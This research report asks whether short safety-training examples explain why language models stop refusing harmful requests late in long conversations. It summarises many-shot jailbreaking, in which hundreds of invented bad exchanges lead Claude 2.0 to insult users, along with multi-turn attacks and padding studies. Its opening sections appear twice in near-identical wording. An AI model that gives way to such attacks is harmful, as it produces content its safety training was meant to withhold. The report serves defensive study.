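# Are long and multi-turn examples missing from safety training, and does that explain why safe behaviour erodes?

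## Safety training, long conversations and the question of cause

After pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests and behave harmlessly. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models in conversation, reports that current models very reliably refuse harmful requests that are made directly and on their own. Safety training is less dependable late in a long conversation, when a model may answer a request it would have refused as an opening message.

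Claude 2.0, a chat model that Anthropic released in 2023, gives a mild example. It answers an ordinary question politely. In 2024 Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, put a series of invented exchanges in front of the question, each showing an assistant that insults the person it is talking to. Five such exchanges made no difference. After 256 of them Claude 2.0 consistently insulted the user too. Requests that the model normally refuses went the same way. In the company's own summary of the work, Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the refusal survives a handful of invented dialogues and gives way after a very large number. (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safety training taught it not to do.)

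The context is all the text a model can read when it writes its next reply. Erosion here means that the model behaves safely less often as the context grows, even when the final request stays the same. One simple explanation is that the examples in safety training are mostly short, so the model never learned to refuse when the context is long.

### How safety training works

Developers combine three methods. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which they give the model a prompt with a good reply and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that reply more probable. The documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a software tool for this step, gives a minimal example in which a user asks what colour the sky is and the assistant answers that it is blue. A safety example has the same form, but pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Meta's researchers began the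 safety training of their 2023 model by collecting adversarial prompts and safe demonstrations of this sort (*Llama 2*, 2023).

Training consists of lowering a number, the loss. For supervised fine-tuning it is

L = −Σ log p(y_t | y_<t)

where y_t is the token at position t (a token is a word or a piece of one), y_<t is everything before it, and p is the probability the model gives. A token that the model already expected adds almost nothing to the sum, and a surprising one adds a lot. The sum normally runs over the tokens of the reply only. The model reads the prompt, which is part of y_<t, but the software skips the prompt's own tokens when it adds up the loss, so the model learns to answer users and not to imitate them.

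In the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Nathan Lambert describes two common ways to train on conversations with several turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. Developers can compute the loss on the final reply alone or on every reply the assistant gives. Those who use only the final reply can still "unroll" a conversation of N turns into N separate examples, each with one more earlier exchange than the last. A ten-turn conversation then yields ten examples with zero to nine earlier exchanges, an average of four and a half, so even a long dialogue supplies a good deal of short-context training.

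The choice of which replies to compute the loss on matters more when the earlier replies are bad. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained a model on contexts that were full of harmful or insulting answers but ended with a proper one. In their main experiment, they computed the loss only on the proper answer. Computing it on every assistant reply would have trained the model to give the bad answers as well.

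Preference optimisation works with pairs of replies. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators compared two replies to the same prompt, from two different models, and marked on a four-level scale how much better the preferred one was, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The developers then fed these comparisons into direct preference optimisation, a method whose loss for one example is

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

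Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this training. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. In safety data, the prompt is a harmful request, y⁺ is a safe reply and y⁻ is a harmful one. Meta ran six rounds of supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation.

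In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scores them, and the update makes high-scoring replies more probable. For Llama 2, Meta trained a reward model specifically for safety and gathered harder adversarial prompts to go with it. Developers still choose the prompts, and therefore the contexts in which the model is trained.

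All three methods change the probability of a reply given a particular context. The loss does not determine what the model does in contexts unlike those in training, which depends on how it generalises. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this, using the expected number of unsafe replies over a conversation of T turns. Two models can have identical preference losses while their counts differ by T, so one could misbehave at every turn and the other never. A low loss on short examples therefore does not guarantee safe behaviour later in a conversation. The proof does not show that short examples are the cause of failure, because it holds for any training set with a finite number of contexts, including long ones.

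### Turns, tokens and shots

People who speak of a "long" conversation may be counting turns, tokens or shots. The last term needs some explanation.

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the context, with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In Ackerman and Panickssery's illustration, a prompt lists English words with their French translations, and the model translates the next English word even without an instruction to do so. Each example, such as a question with its answer, is called a shot. The many-shot prompts discussed here contain tens or hundreds of shots in which an assistant behaves badly, followed by a new request, and the model tends to continue the bad behaviour. Anil and colleagues found that harmful replies become more probable along a regular curve as shots are added, and that in-context learning on harmless tasks follows the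 same kind of curve.

How this happens inside the model is less clear. One line of theory treats in-context learning as a sort of fine-tuning that lasts only as long as the context. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) builds on that theory, but its review of earlier work still lists the specific mechanism behind many-shot jailbreaking as unexplained.

The same input can have a high count of tokens, turns or shots and a low count of the others. The longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used on requests for harmful help ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, but each reached the model as a single message and so had only one real turn. The preference dialogues for Llama 3 average 3.8 turns but only about 1,000 tokens. Pasting a novel in front of a question adds many tokens but no shots.

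Most of the evidence varies one of these counts on purpose and drags another along with it:

- Studies of long documents and padding vary tokens. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LongSafety*, built safety training examples that average 40,900 tokens. A separate benchmark with the same name, *LongSafety* (2025), pairs 1,543 long contexts with instructions likely to draw an unsafe answer.
- Many-shot studies, including the attempts to train the effect away, vary shots. Tokens rise with them.
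- Work on multi-turn attacks, and on training with multi-turn dialogues, varies turns. Here the content changes too, because the user's messages usually approach the harmful goal by degrees.
- In ordinary use of deployed models, turns and tokens grow together and nobody controls either.

A finding about shots, the examples placed in a prompt, may be weak evidence about a rambling sixty-turn chat in which no one has shown the model any bad behaviour to copy.

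### Four claims in one

The explanation from missing examples sounds like a single claim but contains four:

- Safety training data are short.
- Safe behaviour erodes as the context grows.
- The shortness of the data causes the erosion.
- Adding long examples to the data cures it.

Training on only short examples doesn't always harm a model's performance on long ones. When Meta's researchers used only short examples in supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3 lost much of the long-context ability it had gained in pretraining. When they used only short examples in preference optimisation, it lost none of that ability, as long as it already did well on long tasks after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspected this was because preference optimisation involved fewer training steps. They were testing capability rather than safety, but their results suggest that the length of a dataset's examples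 isn't enough to predict its effect.

Whether safe behaviour erodes also has to be tested separately. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for models that use tools, and padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. When the padding was random tokens, the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano rose from about 5% to about 40%. The rate for xAI's Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and fell, to about 10% according to the abstract but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

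Even Grok 4 Fast's falling refusal rate is hard to interpret. At 200,000 tokens the model could no longer complete the harmless versions of the tasks either, so it refused less without doing more harm. The researchers also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals in other models. I don't think these results demonstrate erosion in general, though they do rule out the idea that every model stops refusing as the context gets longer.

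## Safety training, long conversations and the question of cause

Safety training follows pretraining and teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and behave harmlessly. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models in conversation, reports that current models reliably refuse a direct harmful request when it arrives alone. Late in a long conversation, models refuse less reliably and may answer a request they would have refused as an opening message.

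Claude 2.0, a chat model that Anthropic released in 2023, gives a mild example. It answers an ordinary question politely. In 2024 Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, put a series of invented exchanges in front of the question, each showing an assistant that insults the person it is talking to. Five such exchanges made no difference. After 256 of them Claude 2.0 consistently insulted the user too. Requests that the model normally refuses went the same way. In the company's own summary of the work, Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the refusal survives a handful of invented dialogues and gives way after a very large number. (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safety training taught it not to do.)

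A model's context is all the text it can read when it writes its next reply. Erosion here means a fall in the rate of safe behaviour as the context grows while the final request stays the same. One possible explanation is that the examples in safety training are mostly short, so the model was never taught to refuse in long contexts.

### How safety training works

Developers combine three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model a prompt with a good reply and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that reply more probable. In a simple example from the documentation of Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a software tool for this step, a user asks what colour the sky is and the assistant answers that it is blue. A safety example has the same form, with a harmful request in place of the question and a refusal in place of the answer. Meta's researchers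 describe in *Llama 2* (2023) how they began their model's safety training by collecting adversarial prompts and safe demonstrations of this kind.

Training consists of lowering a number, the loss. For supervised fine-tuning it is

L = −Σ log p(y_t | y_<t)

where y_t is the token at position t (a token is a word or a piece of one), y_<t is everything before it, and p is the probability the model gives. A token that the model already expected adds almost nothing to the sum, and a surprising one adds a lot. The sum normally runs over the tokens of the reply only. The model reads the prompt, which is part of y_<t, but the software skips the prompt's own tokens when it adds up the loss, so the model learns to answer users and not to imitate them.

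In the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Nathan Lambert describes two common ways to train on conversations with several turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply). Developers can compute the loss on the final reply alone or on every reply. If they use only the final reply, they can still "unroll" a conversation of N turns into N examples, each ending with a different reply and including all the exchanges before it. A ten-turn conversation then yields examples with zero to nine earlier exchanges, or 4.5 on average, so even a long conversation provides a good deal of short-context training.

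The choice matters more when the earlier replies are bad. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained a model on contexts that contain many harmful or insulting answers and end with a proper one. In their main experiment, they computed the loss only on the proper answer. Computing it on every assistant reply would have trained the model to give the bad answers as well.

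Preference optimisation works with pairs of replies. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators compared two replies to the same prompt, from two different models, and marked on a four-level scale how much better the preferred one was, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The developers then used these comparisons for direct preference optimisation, a method whose loss for one example is

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

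Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy made before that training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the frozen copy as the baseline. In safety data, the prompt is a harmful request, y⁺ a safe reply and y⁻ a harmful one. Meta ran six rounds of supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation.

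In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies instead of learning from prewritten ones. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For Llama 2, Meta trained a reward model specifically for safety and gathered harder adversarial prompts to use with it. The developers still choose the prompts, and therefore the contexts in which the model is trained.

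All three methods change the probability of a reply given a particular context. The model's behaviour in contexts unlike those used in training depends on how it generalises, and a low training loss does not by itself guarantee that it will be safe there. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can have identical preference losses while their expected numbers of unsafe replies over a conversation of T turns differ by T. This means one model could misbehave at every turn and the other never. The proof holds for any training set with a finite number of contexts, including long ones, so it is not an argument against short examples in particular.

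### Turns, tokens and shots

People who speak of a "long" conversation may be counting turns, tokens or shots. The last term needs some explanation.

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the context without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In Ackerman and Panickssery's example, a prompt lists English words with their French translations, and the model then translates the next English word into French. Each question paired with its answer is called a shot. The many-shot prompts discussed here contain tens or hundreds of shots in which an assistant behaves badly, followed by a new request, and the model tends to respond the same way. Anil and colleagues found that harmful replies become more likely along a regular curve as the number of shots grows, and that in-context learning on harmless tasks follows the same kind of curve.

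How this happens inside the model is less clear. In one theory, in-context learning acts as a kind of fine-tuning that lasts only as long as the context does. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) bases its proposed defence on that theory, but its review of earlier work lists the specific mechanism of many-shot jailbreaking as still unexplained.

A conversation can have a high count of tokens, turns or shots without having a high count of the others. The longest prompts that Anil and colleagues tried had nearly 70,000 tokens, but each was sent as a single message and so had only one real turn. The preference dialogues for Llama 3 have 3.8 turns on average but only about 1,000 tokens. Pasting a novel in front of a question adds many tokens but no shots.

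Most of the evidence varies one of these counts on purpose and drags another along with it:

- Studies of long documents and padding vary tokens. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LongSafety*, built safety training examples that average 40,900 tokens. A separate benchmark with the same name, *LongSafety* (2025), pairs 1,543 long contexts with instructions likely to draw an unsafe answer.
- Many-shot studies, including the attempts to train the effect away, vary shots. Tokens rise with them.
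- Work on multi-turn attacks, and on training with multi-turn dialogues, varies turns. The content changes too, because the user's messages usually approach the harmful goal by degrees.
- In ordinary use of deployed models, turns and tokens grow together and nobody controls either.

A finding about prompts that contain examples of bad behaviour may therefore be weak evidence about a rambling sixty-turn chat that gives the model no such examples to copy.

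### Four claims in one

The explanation from missing examples sounds like a single claim but contains four:

- Safety training data are short.
- Safe behaviour erodes as the context grows.
- The shortness of the data causes the erosion.
- Adding long examples to the data cures it.

Any of these can be true while another is false. Training on short examples, for instance, does not always harm performance in long contexts. When Meta's researchers used only short examples in supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3 lost a significant part of the long-context ability it had gained in pretraining. They saw no such loss from using only short examples in preference optimisation, provided the supervised stage had gone well on long tasks. They suspected this was because preference optimisation involved fewer training steps. These tests measured capability, not safety, but they suggest that the length of a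 dataset's examples is not enough to predict its effect.

Whether safe behaviour erodes also has to be tested separately. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for models that use tools, with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. With random tokens as padding, the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano rose from about 5% to about 40%. The rate for xAI's Grok 4 Fast fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only to half its starting value according to the results section. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

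Grok 4 Fast's lower refusal rate at 200,000 tokens did not mean it did more harm, because at that length it could no longer complete the harmless versions of the tasks either. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals in other models. Their results count against the idea that every model refuses less as the context grows, but they don't show how common real erosion of safe behaviour is.

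Longer conversations also give a model more chances to fail. Li and colleagues point out that if a model fails with probability at least p at each turn, it fails at least once in T turns with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)^T. With a constant 5% chance of failure per turn, the chance of at least one failure in ten turns is about 40%, although the model is no weaker at the tenth turn than at the first. Attackers in a conversation can also retry and change direction. According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that breaks multi-turn attacks into their components, one attack may outperform another simply because it has a larger search budget. The same may be true when ten-turn attacks outperform single-turn ones.

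If developers add long examples and the erosion stops, the missing examples may have been the cause. But the new examples may instead have taught the model to recognise a suspicious format, masking a fault that lies elsewhere. Anil and colleagues, for example, cut the attack success rate in one test from 61% to 2% without any training, by placing a written warning before and after a many-shot prompt, but this doesn't show that the model had been failing because it lacked warnings.

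Huang and colleagues came closer to testing the cause. They made a second version of their training set with the same questions and replies but without the long contexts. Models trained on this short version, mixed with general long-context data, improved less on long-context safety than models trained on the full version.

Safety training on many-shot prompts can fail even if a lack of long examples is the cause, because the training prompts may still be too short. Anil and colleagues trained models to answer such prompts safely, but additional shots still made harmful replies more likely at much the same rate. Their training prompts had at most ten shots, while the tests went up to 30, so the training supplied only some of the missing length. Ackerman and Panickssery later trained a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on prompts of up to 65 shots and found that the rate dropped substantially.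 They tested only up to 48 shots, so their results do not show what happens beyond the range covered in training.

### Three answers

Huang and colleagues argue that safe behaviour erodes in long contexts because developers taught models to refuse only in short ones, and the refusals do not carry over. If they are right, training on long safety examples should fix failures that short examples cannot.

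Anil and colleagues instead attribute the erosion of safe behaviour to in-context learning, which overrode safety training in their experiments once the context held enough examples of bad behaviour. On the strongest version of this view, training of any length only increases the prompt length needed to get a harmful reply.

Others doubt that length is the main problem, and point to what the model learns from each example or to how a conversation can hide the user's aim. Li and colleagues, for instance, train only on single-turn examples, change how much each token of the reply counts, and report fewer harmful replies in multi-turn attacks than with earlier methods.

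## How long the examples in safety training data are

The claim that safety data is short is the easiest of the four to check, at least for datasets that anyone can download. It holds up well when length is measured in tokens, but is often too strong when length is measured in turns. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, a paper on models that read images as well as text, write that single-turn data and dialogues built from fixed templates still dominate safety training. Yet two of the best-known public collections consist of multi-turn conversations between people and a model, and researchers still train on one of them.

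### What the public datasets contain

Anthropic built the HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for helpful and harmless) from paid workers' chats with its models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the worker saw two possible replies at every step and picked one before the conversation continued. A typical conversation produced about four of these comparisons. The whole set has roughly 160,000 comparisons, but only about 44,000 come from workers who were trying to draw out harmful replies. The rest concern helpfulness.

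Meta measured the same data when it compared public preference sets with its own for *Llama 2*. The harmlessness part averaged 3.0 turns per conversation and 152.5 tokens per example, including the earlier exchanges. So the examples are often multi-turn, but they average only a little over a hundred English words. Of the seven public sets in Meta's comparison, only Anthropic's two had more than one turn.

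Anthropic also released its red-team conversations, in which people attack a model to find its faults. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked workers to keep each attack going for four turns. Most of the 38,961 conversations have one to four turns, and some are longer.

Later datasets have fewer turns per example, partly because their makers discarded some. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the prompts for *BeaverTails* from red-team conversations, including Anthropic's, but kept only the opening question of each. They had a small model write several answers to each question. The questions average 13.6 words and the answers about 61. The headline figure of 333,963 labelled pairs counts the same pairs repeatedly, because several workers labelled each one. The dataset has 99,734 distinct pairs, built on 16,851 questions.

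*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same university, has more and richer prompts. The researchers used a model to add context to prompts that might otherwise be too terse. Each example is still one question with one answer.

WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 prompts and responses from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), is a similar case. The paper searched for hostile prompts in two large logs of real chatbot use, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, but only in the single-turn conversations, so it left out whatever people had tried over several turns.

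| Dataset | Examples | Turns | Average length | What the label or target covers | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | 43,966 comparisons | 3.0 on average | 152.5 tokens | Last reply in each example | *Llama 2* |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness part | 122,387 comparisons | 3.0 on average | 251.5 tokens | Last reply in each example | *Llama 2* |
| Anthropic red-team conversations | 38,961 conversations | Mostly 1 to 4 | – | Whole conversation | Ganguli and colleagues |
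| BeaverTails | 333,963 labelled pairs | 1 | About 75 words | The only reply | Ji and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 265,000 pairs | 1 | – | The only reply | Ji and colleagues |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 pairs | 1 | – | The only reply | *WildTeaming at Scale* |
| SPA-VL (images and text) | 100,788 | 1 | – | The only reply | Hu and colleagues |
| BeaverTails-V (images and text) | 30,000 | 1 | – | The only reply | Hu and colleagues |
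| Meta's data for Llama 2, safety and helpfulness together (not public) | 1,418,091 comparisons | 3.9 on average | 798.5 tokens | Last reply in each example | *Llama 2* |
| Meta's preference data for Llama 3, all subjects (not public) | – | 3.8 on average | 1,041.6 tokens | Last reply in each example | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |

The examples are therefore better described as "short" than as "single-turn". The longest average in the table is about 1,000 tokens, while the longest many-shot prompts that Anil and colleagues tried had nearly 70,000. However, a dataset with a low average could still contain a few very long examples, and Meta's two rows cover much more than safety data.

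Some newer datasets have longer examples. Hu and colleagues' training dialogues average a little over six turns, and the examples in *LongSafety* average 40,900 tokens, but researchers built both specifically to address the shortage of long and multi-turn examples. Work on other questions still tends to use the older datasets. *Suan* (2026), a paper on preference optimisation for safety, trains on 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and on a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 27,000 samples.

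### What the later turns contain

For the harmlessness chats in HH-RLHF, Anthropic told workers to pick the more harmful of two replies, and the chat continued from that reply. By the third turn, the context held two replies that a worker had picked as the worse of a pair. Training then favoured the reply that the worker had passed over. HH-RLHF therefore contains the kind of example one would want for preventing erosion, in which the assistant has slipped and should now do better, but never with very many slips in a row.

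Bai and colleagues thought this procedure had hurt their models. They write that the models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request looks like past the first turn, because the data showed what to avoid but gave little guidance on what to do instead. A flat refusal was enough to score well. Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling a mildly displeased user to seek therapy. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they recommended that others let workers choose the better reply at each step.

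This complicates the idea that missing examples explain why safe behaviour erodes. A developer could add thousands of long conversations and still include no examples of good behaviour late in a conversation, if both replies being compared at every late turn are poor. Meta's safety comparisons partly had this weakness. Both replies were unsafe in 35% of them, both were safe in 47%, and one was safe and the other unsafe in the remaining 18%.

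There is also some evidence that a few extra turns don't much affect the reward signal. Bai and colleagues checked how often their reward model, which they call a preference model, agreed with the workers at each turn. Agreement was slightly higher on the first turn and almost level after that. The test mixed helpfulness with harmlessness and covered only conversations as long as the workers had produced, so it can't rule out a decline by turn forty.

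These datasets differ from what hostile users write in more than length. *WildTeaming at Scale* found about six separate tricks per prompt in the real prompts it collected, against about two in samples from HH-RLHF and two other public safety sets. Part of that gap comes from selection, because the paper kept only real prompts that got a harmful answer out of a lightly trained model and describes no such filter for the other samples. Still, a model trained on HH-RLHF would meet unfamiliar material even in the first message of a hostile conversation.

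### How real conversations compare

Llama 3's preference data give a rough idea of how quickly a conversation becomes longer than its training examples. The average user message in that data is 44.5 tokens and the average reply is 284, so one turn is about 330 tokens. That is already twice the length of the average harmlessness example in HH-RLHF, including the example's earlier turns. Ten such turns would come to about 3,300 tokens, three times the average example in Llama 3's own data, and sixty would come to nearly 20,000, about nineteen times that average. These estimates are based on paid annotators' chats, and people who paste in documents or code will reach these lengths much sooner.

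Logs of public use are better evidence about real users, but they are also biased. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where visitors talk to two unnamed models at once and vote for the one they prefer. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, and its records include multi-turn conversations. Visitors comparing two models have little reason to continue once the winner is clear, so these records probably underrepresent the long chats that people have with an assistant they use every day.

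The share of very long conversations matters more than the average length in judging whether missing examples explain why safe behaviour erodes. If most real chats last only a few turns, a dataset with three or four turns per conversation represents ordinary use fairly well, but it would prepare a model for almost none of the very long ones. Even if only one in a thousand conversations were very long, a service that handles a million a day would have a thousand of them daily.

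### Why the examples are short

Collecting conversations from paid workers is slow and expensive. Ganguli and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, or less than two dollars per conversation. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which allows about six minutes for each four-turn conversation. At that pace, a sixty-turn conversation would take up to an hour and a half. The workers were paid at least $60,000 in total. At the same price per turn, the same number of sixty-turn conversations would have cost at least $900,000, not counting engineering and computing, which already cost far more than the workers did.

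How workers were paid probably mattered too. A worker who earns a fixed sum per set of five earns nothing extra for a fifth or tenth turn. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. But Mechanical Turk produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of their data.

Labelling also gets harder as conversations get longer. The released red-team data contain one human rating per conversation, from 0 to 4, for how well the attack succeeded, which doesn't show which reply first went wrong. The data also include an automatic score for the worst reply, but Ganguli and colleagues warn that this score is noisy. Choosing between replies at every turn avoids the problem but requires a human decision each time. Those decisions are unreliable even when each example is a single question and answer, as in BeaverTails. Ji and colleagues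 report that workers on that dataset agreed about 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. Judging the fortieth reply of a conversation in which the user has gradually revealed a harmful aim is surely no easier.

Computing limits seem to be a weak explanation for the short examples, at least in the older data. Anthropic's early preference models could read 1,024 tokens, and a later one 2,048. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on sequences of 4,096 tokens, which it filled by joining many separate prompts and answers. The average harmlessness example used only about 15% of the smallest of these limits, so longer conversations would have fit, but nobody had written them.

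The limits do matter for examples of tens of thousands of tokens. A standard language model compares each token with every token before it, so part of the computation grows with the square of the length. To train models of 7 billion parameters or more on *LongSafety*, Huang and colleagues used sixteen A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. They set the maximum length at 32,000 tokens, which is below the dataset's average, so many examples could not have fitted in full.

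Recorded conversations can also go out of date when developers retrain the model, because each user message depends on the model's earlier replies. The retrained model might have answered the first message differently, in which case the rest of the conversation no longer follows. The problem grows with every turn. Meta already had to collect new comparisons from its latest model before each round of tuning, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on replies unlike those it learned from. Hu and colleagues likewise criticise multi-turn safety data written in advance, because the attacker can't react to what the model does.

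One way around this is to split recorded conversations into one example per turn and have the current model write only the last reply in each. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) calls this single-turn reinforcement learning and describes it as widely used. Despite the name, the context can hold many earlier exchanges, so this report counts these as multi-turn examples. However, the model is trained on only one reply at a time and never has to continue a conversation that contains its own earlier mistakes.

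The alternative is to have a second model simulate the user and respond to whatever the first one writes. In the same study, training over whole conversations consistently matched or beat the single-reply method only when the simulated user was sufficiently human-like. The study was about helpful assistants, not safety, and one of its tests favoured the single-reply method by design. Safety developers have to simulate a user who hides what they want and changes approach after a refusal, which is harder.

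### What developers do not publish

This evidence covers only data that someone chose to release or measure. *WildTeaming at Scale* notes that the safety training data of every frontier model was closed, even where the developer had released the model's weights. The public sets are therefore weak evidence about what went into the leading commercial models. They are even weaker evidence about recent models, because developers have had years to react to published attacks.

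A public dataset such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains only part of the data used to train a model. For reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their collected conversations and 369,000 written by a language model, so nearly three quarters of the prompts did not come from workers' conversations with the models. Meta trained Llama 2's safety reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and its own safety data, and mixed in 10% helpfulness data.

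Claude 2.0 began to insult its users after 256 examples, but there is no published record of how long its safety training examples were. The Llama models are better for studying whether the length of safety examples is linked to the erosion of safe behaviour, because outsiders can test and retrain them and Meta has published average lengths for the preference data. But Meta's figures for Llama 3 divide those data into general English, coding, multilingual, and reasoning and tools, with no separate category for safety.

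## The case that missing long examples are the main cause

The public safety datasets are short, and some researchers argue that this shortness causes erosion. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- A model behaves reliably only in contexts similar to those in its training data.
- A context of tens of thousands of tokens is unlike anything in ordinary safety data.
- Developers do use long contexts to train general abilities, such as summarising a report.
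- So as the context grows, the model can still carry out a request but becomes less likely to refuse a harmful one.

Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift when a model meets inputs that differ systematically from its training data. The average loss over a training set shows why such a gap could survive training:

L = Σ q(n) · L(n)

Here q(n) is the share of training examples whose context has length n, and L(n) is the average loss on those examples. If one example in a thousand is long, even total failure on long examples adds very little to the overall loss L, so training does little to correct it. If no safety example is long, behaviour in long contexts depends entirely on whether refusals learned on short prompts carry over. *LongPO* (2025), a paper on preference training for long contexts, puts the share of long examples in Llama 3.1's post-training data at about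 0.1%. That figure covers all subjects, not only safety.

### How developers train long-context ability

*Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the imbalance in unusual detail. Alibaba's Qwen team pretrained the models in five stages, with contexts growing from 4,096 tokens to 262,144. On RULER, a test of long-context comprehension, the 14-billion-parameter model's score with 128,000-token inputs rose from 37.6 after the 32,768-token stage to 87.6 after the last stage. Supervised fine-tuning then included examples of up to 262,144 tokens, but preference training used none longer than 8,192.

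If the long fine-tuning examples include no refusals, they may also teach a model to comply whenever the context is long, which would be worse than teaching it nothing about refusal at that length. For many of the examples, a model wrote questions about long documents and software built on the same model answered them. The tasks that Yang and colleagues list include summarising, finding information, reasoning and coding, but not refusing. The resulting model is trained on thousands of long documents followed by a helpful answer, possibly with no long refusals to balance them.

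Models like these encode the distance between tokens and do badly at distances that never came up in training. Pretraining on long texts fixes that for every ability, so unfamiliar length alone can't explain why refusal would fail while other abilities survive. The argument holds only if refusal in particular is tied to short contexts.

General ability can also decline as the context gets longer. Hadeliya and colleagues found that models with advertised limits of one or two million tokens lost more than half their performance by 100,000 tokens, on both harmless and harmful tasks. They suggest that training on short sequences may explain this loss. They are less specific about the changes in refusal, which they suggest may come from differences in safety mechanisms and training.

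### Training on long safety examples

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the argument. Their dataset has about 17,000 long training examples across eight tasks, each example ending in a safe reply. Five tasks pair a harmless document with a misleading or harmful question, two insert harmful statements into a harmless document, and only one uses a context that is harmful throughout.

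The researchers fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model for 1,000 steps of eight examples, which covered fewer than half of the 17,000 examples. They then tested each model on about 1,000 multiple-choice questions on long contexts, cutting the middle out of any context longer than 32,000 tokens. A typical question offers four answers: one that misunderstands the task, one that misses the relevant information, one that recognises the danger but is still unsafe, and one that is safe. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model prefers the safe answer.

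| Model | All tasks, 32k tokens | Tasks not in training, 32k | All tasks, 128k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 → 50.6 | 44.9 → 56.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.8 → 52.2 | 45.3 → 53.9 | 43.7 → 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4 → 66.5 | 46.4 → 69.4 | 49.6 → 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.7 → 42.8 | 28.4 → 35.7 | 37.3 → 45.5 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 40.9 → 47.2 | 42.2 → 51.3 | 40.4 → 46.0 |
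| InternLM3 8B | 48.4 → 56.3 | 42.2 → 53.7 | 49.2 → 56.7 |

Every model improved, by 7.7 points on average. The average gain was the same when the researchers raised the limit to 128,000 tokens, four times the training length, although Llama 3.1 8B kept only 1.4 points of its gain. The higher limit is a weaker test than it sounds because the test contexts average 41,900 tokens and few come near 128,000. Raising the limit mostly restores text that the researchers had cut.

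The scores before training show little erosion. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, only Llama 3.2 3B lost more than two points, and Llama 3.1 8B gained six. Any loss that length causes in the other models must happen below 32,000 tokens, which this comparison doesn't cover.

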